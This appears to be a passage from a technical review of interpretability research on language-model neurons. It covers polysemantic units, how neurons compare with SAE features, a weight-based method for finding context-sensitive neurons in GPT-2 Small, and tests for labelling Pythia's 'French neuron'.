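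### Units with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but the examples that activate them most strongly can hide this. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron in an early layer of the smallest Pythia model that responds to "factors" in "prime factors", among many other word combinations. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who saw only these would have labelled it a German neuron.

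In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to count such meanings automatically. Their system collects text that strongly activates a neuron, breaks the neuron's description into simple conditions and groups similar conditions. It found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. These numbers depend on how the system groups the conditions, and they may miss meanings associated with weak activity because the system used only high-activity text.

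Separate descriptions also leave a lot unexplained. In Llama, the correlation between the activity they predicted and the real activity averaged 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the layer. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance. Anyone who finds several meanings should report how much of the unit's total activity each one explains, and how much remains unexplained.

Even when a unit responds to several groups of inputs, one broader description may cover them all. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* identified neurons for athletes in particular sports, but most turned out to be active on anything related to the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada.

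A group of neurons can also represent something that none of them represents clearly alone. In Pythia 1B, three neurons were each active on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases. Their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word combinations tested. Removing one of them might have little effect, and labelling any one of them "social security" would be wrong.

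### Neurons or SAE features

SAEs are meant to solve this problem by replacing neurons with features that each have one meaning. Researchers disagree about whether they succeed well enough to be worth the added complexity.

Several recent results favour SAE features. Liu and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that a typical neuron still needs more than one description. Tian and colleagues found that most of the features they tested were active on most of the similar new texts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which mainly argues for neurons, also contains evidence for features. Its experiments find the smallest set of units that reproduces a model's choice between singular and plural verbs when all other units are set to their averages. With integrated gradients, a common way of ranking units by their effect, this took fewer SAE features than neurons.

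In that 2026 paper, the case for neurons depends on two changes to the comparison. Earlier studies measured the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together. Measuring the neurons directly reduced the number of units needed about 100-fold. Switching to a different ranking method, RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the verb choice almost perfectly.

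Neurons are also part of the model, while an SAE reconstructs the model's activity with some error. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that common SAE scores can be almost as high for random networks as for trained ones, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger.

The verb experiments covered four simple sentence templates, with 40 test pairs for each. A neuron with five meanings could have a single clear role in such sentences, so the result doesn't show that neurons have one meaning across all text. Neurons now look at least as practical as SAE features for finding the units behind a narrow behaviour. But a label such as "French detector" has to hold on any text, so both kinds of unit should go through the same tests before being given one.

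### Finding context-sensitive neurons from the weights

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found neurons that respond to earlier text, and did so without first recording their activity on a large collection of documents. The method uses six attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that spread their attention over many earlier tokens. An attention weight is one token's score divided by the sum of all the scores, so it normally depends on the whole text. For these heads, the sum is fairly stable from one text to another, so Gibson replaces it with its value on a single "calibration text".

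Each earlier token's contribution to a neuron can then be calculated separately. With the current token and position fixed, the six heads contribute approximately

$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i\; c_j(x_i)$$

to neuron $j$, where $\text{pos}_i$ is a weight for position $i$ and $c_j(x_i)$ is the effect of the token there. Since the weights determine $c_j$ for every token in the vocabulary, one can list the tokens that raise or lower each neuron most.

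Gibson describes neuron 704 as distinguishing Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that raise it most include "favour", "centre", "London" and "BBC", and those that lower it most include "favor", "center", "Texas" and "baseball". The method can find neurons that are inactive on the calibration text, as this one was.

On 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the approximate and real contributions of the six heads was 0.95. The approximation was worse for unusual texts. On the Bible, which has an abnormal density of common words such as "the", it consistently underestimated the heads' contribution to a religious neuron. The method covers only the first layer, and it doesn't work easily with the way Pythia represents position, so it can't yet explain Pythia's French neuron.

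The list for neuron 704 mixes British spellings with British places and institutions, so the neuron may respond to the subject as well as the variety of English. The formula predicts that an article about London in American spelling will push the neuron's activation in both directions. Minimal pairs that change the subject and spelling separately would show which effect is larger.

### What it would take to label the French unit

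A unit that stays active through a French paragraph might detect French, hold a memory of it, or do neither, and each possibility leads to different predictions about the unit's activity.

| Test | French detector | Memory of French | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text of many kinds and on many subjects | Active on most tokens, including commas | Active from soon after the French begins | Active only with certain words, subjects or spellings |
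| English text about France | Inactive | Inactive | Possibly active |
| Text in Spanish or German | Inactive | Inactive | Possibly active |
| Setting the unit to its English value at one French token, with the text unchanged | Returns to its French value at the next token | Stays low for many tokens | Either |
| Holding the unit at its English value throughout | Predictions get worse mainly on French, if the network uses it | The same | No particular effect on French is expected |

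To call the unit a French detector, a researcher would need to repeat the first three results on new documents, with thresholds set in advance, and show that the unit passes the minimal pairs that separate French from the alternatives. The unit should also return to its French value after a change at a single token. The last row addresses a separate question, whether the network uses the unit. A unit that passes every other test but has no more effect than matched random units contains information about French that the network may not use.

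Showing that a unit is a memory of French requires the same evidence of selectivity, plus evidence of carry-over. The researcher should also vary what switches the unit on and off. If Spanish or German also switches it on, and only English switches it off, it is a memory of non-English text. A recurrent cell could be partly a detector and partly a memory. In that case, reporting the fraction of a change that carries over is more informative than choosing one label.

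Pythia's architecture already rules out memory as an explanation for the French neuron's activity on a fixed text. The existing evidence favours a detector, since the neuron is nearly inactive on most other text and zeroing it in the smallest model mainly harms predictions on French. But it also responds to French names in other languages, so "French text and things strongly associated with France" is a more accurate label for now. The pairs that vary the language and the subject separately would show how much each contributes. Zeroing the neuron had little effect in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so researchers would also need to remove groups of neurons there to learn whether the model represents French redundantly or hardly uses this neuron.
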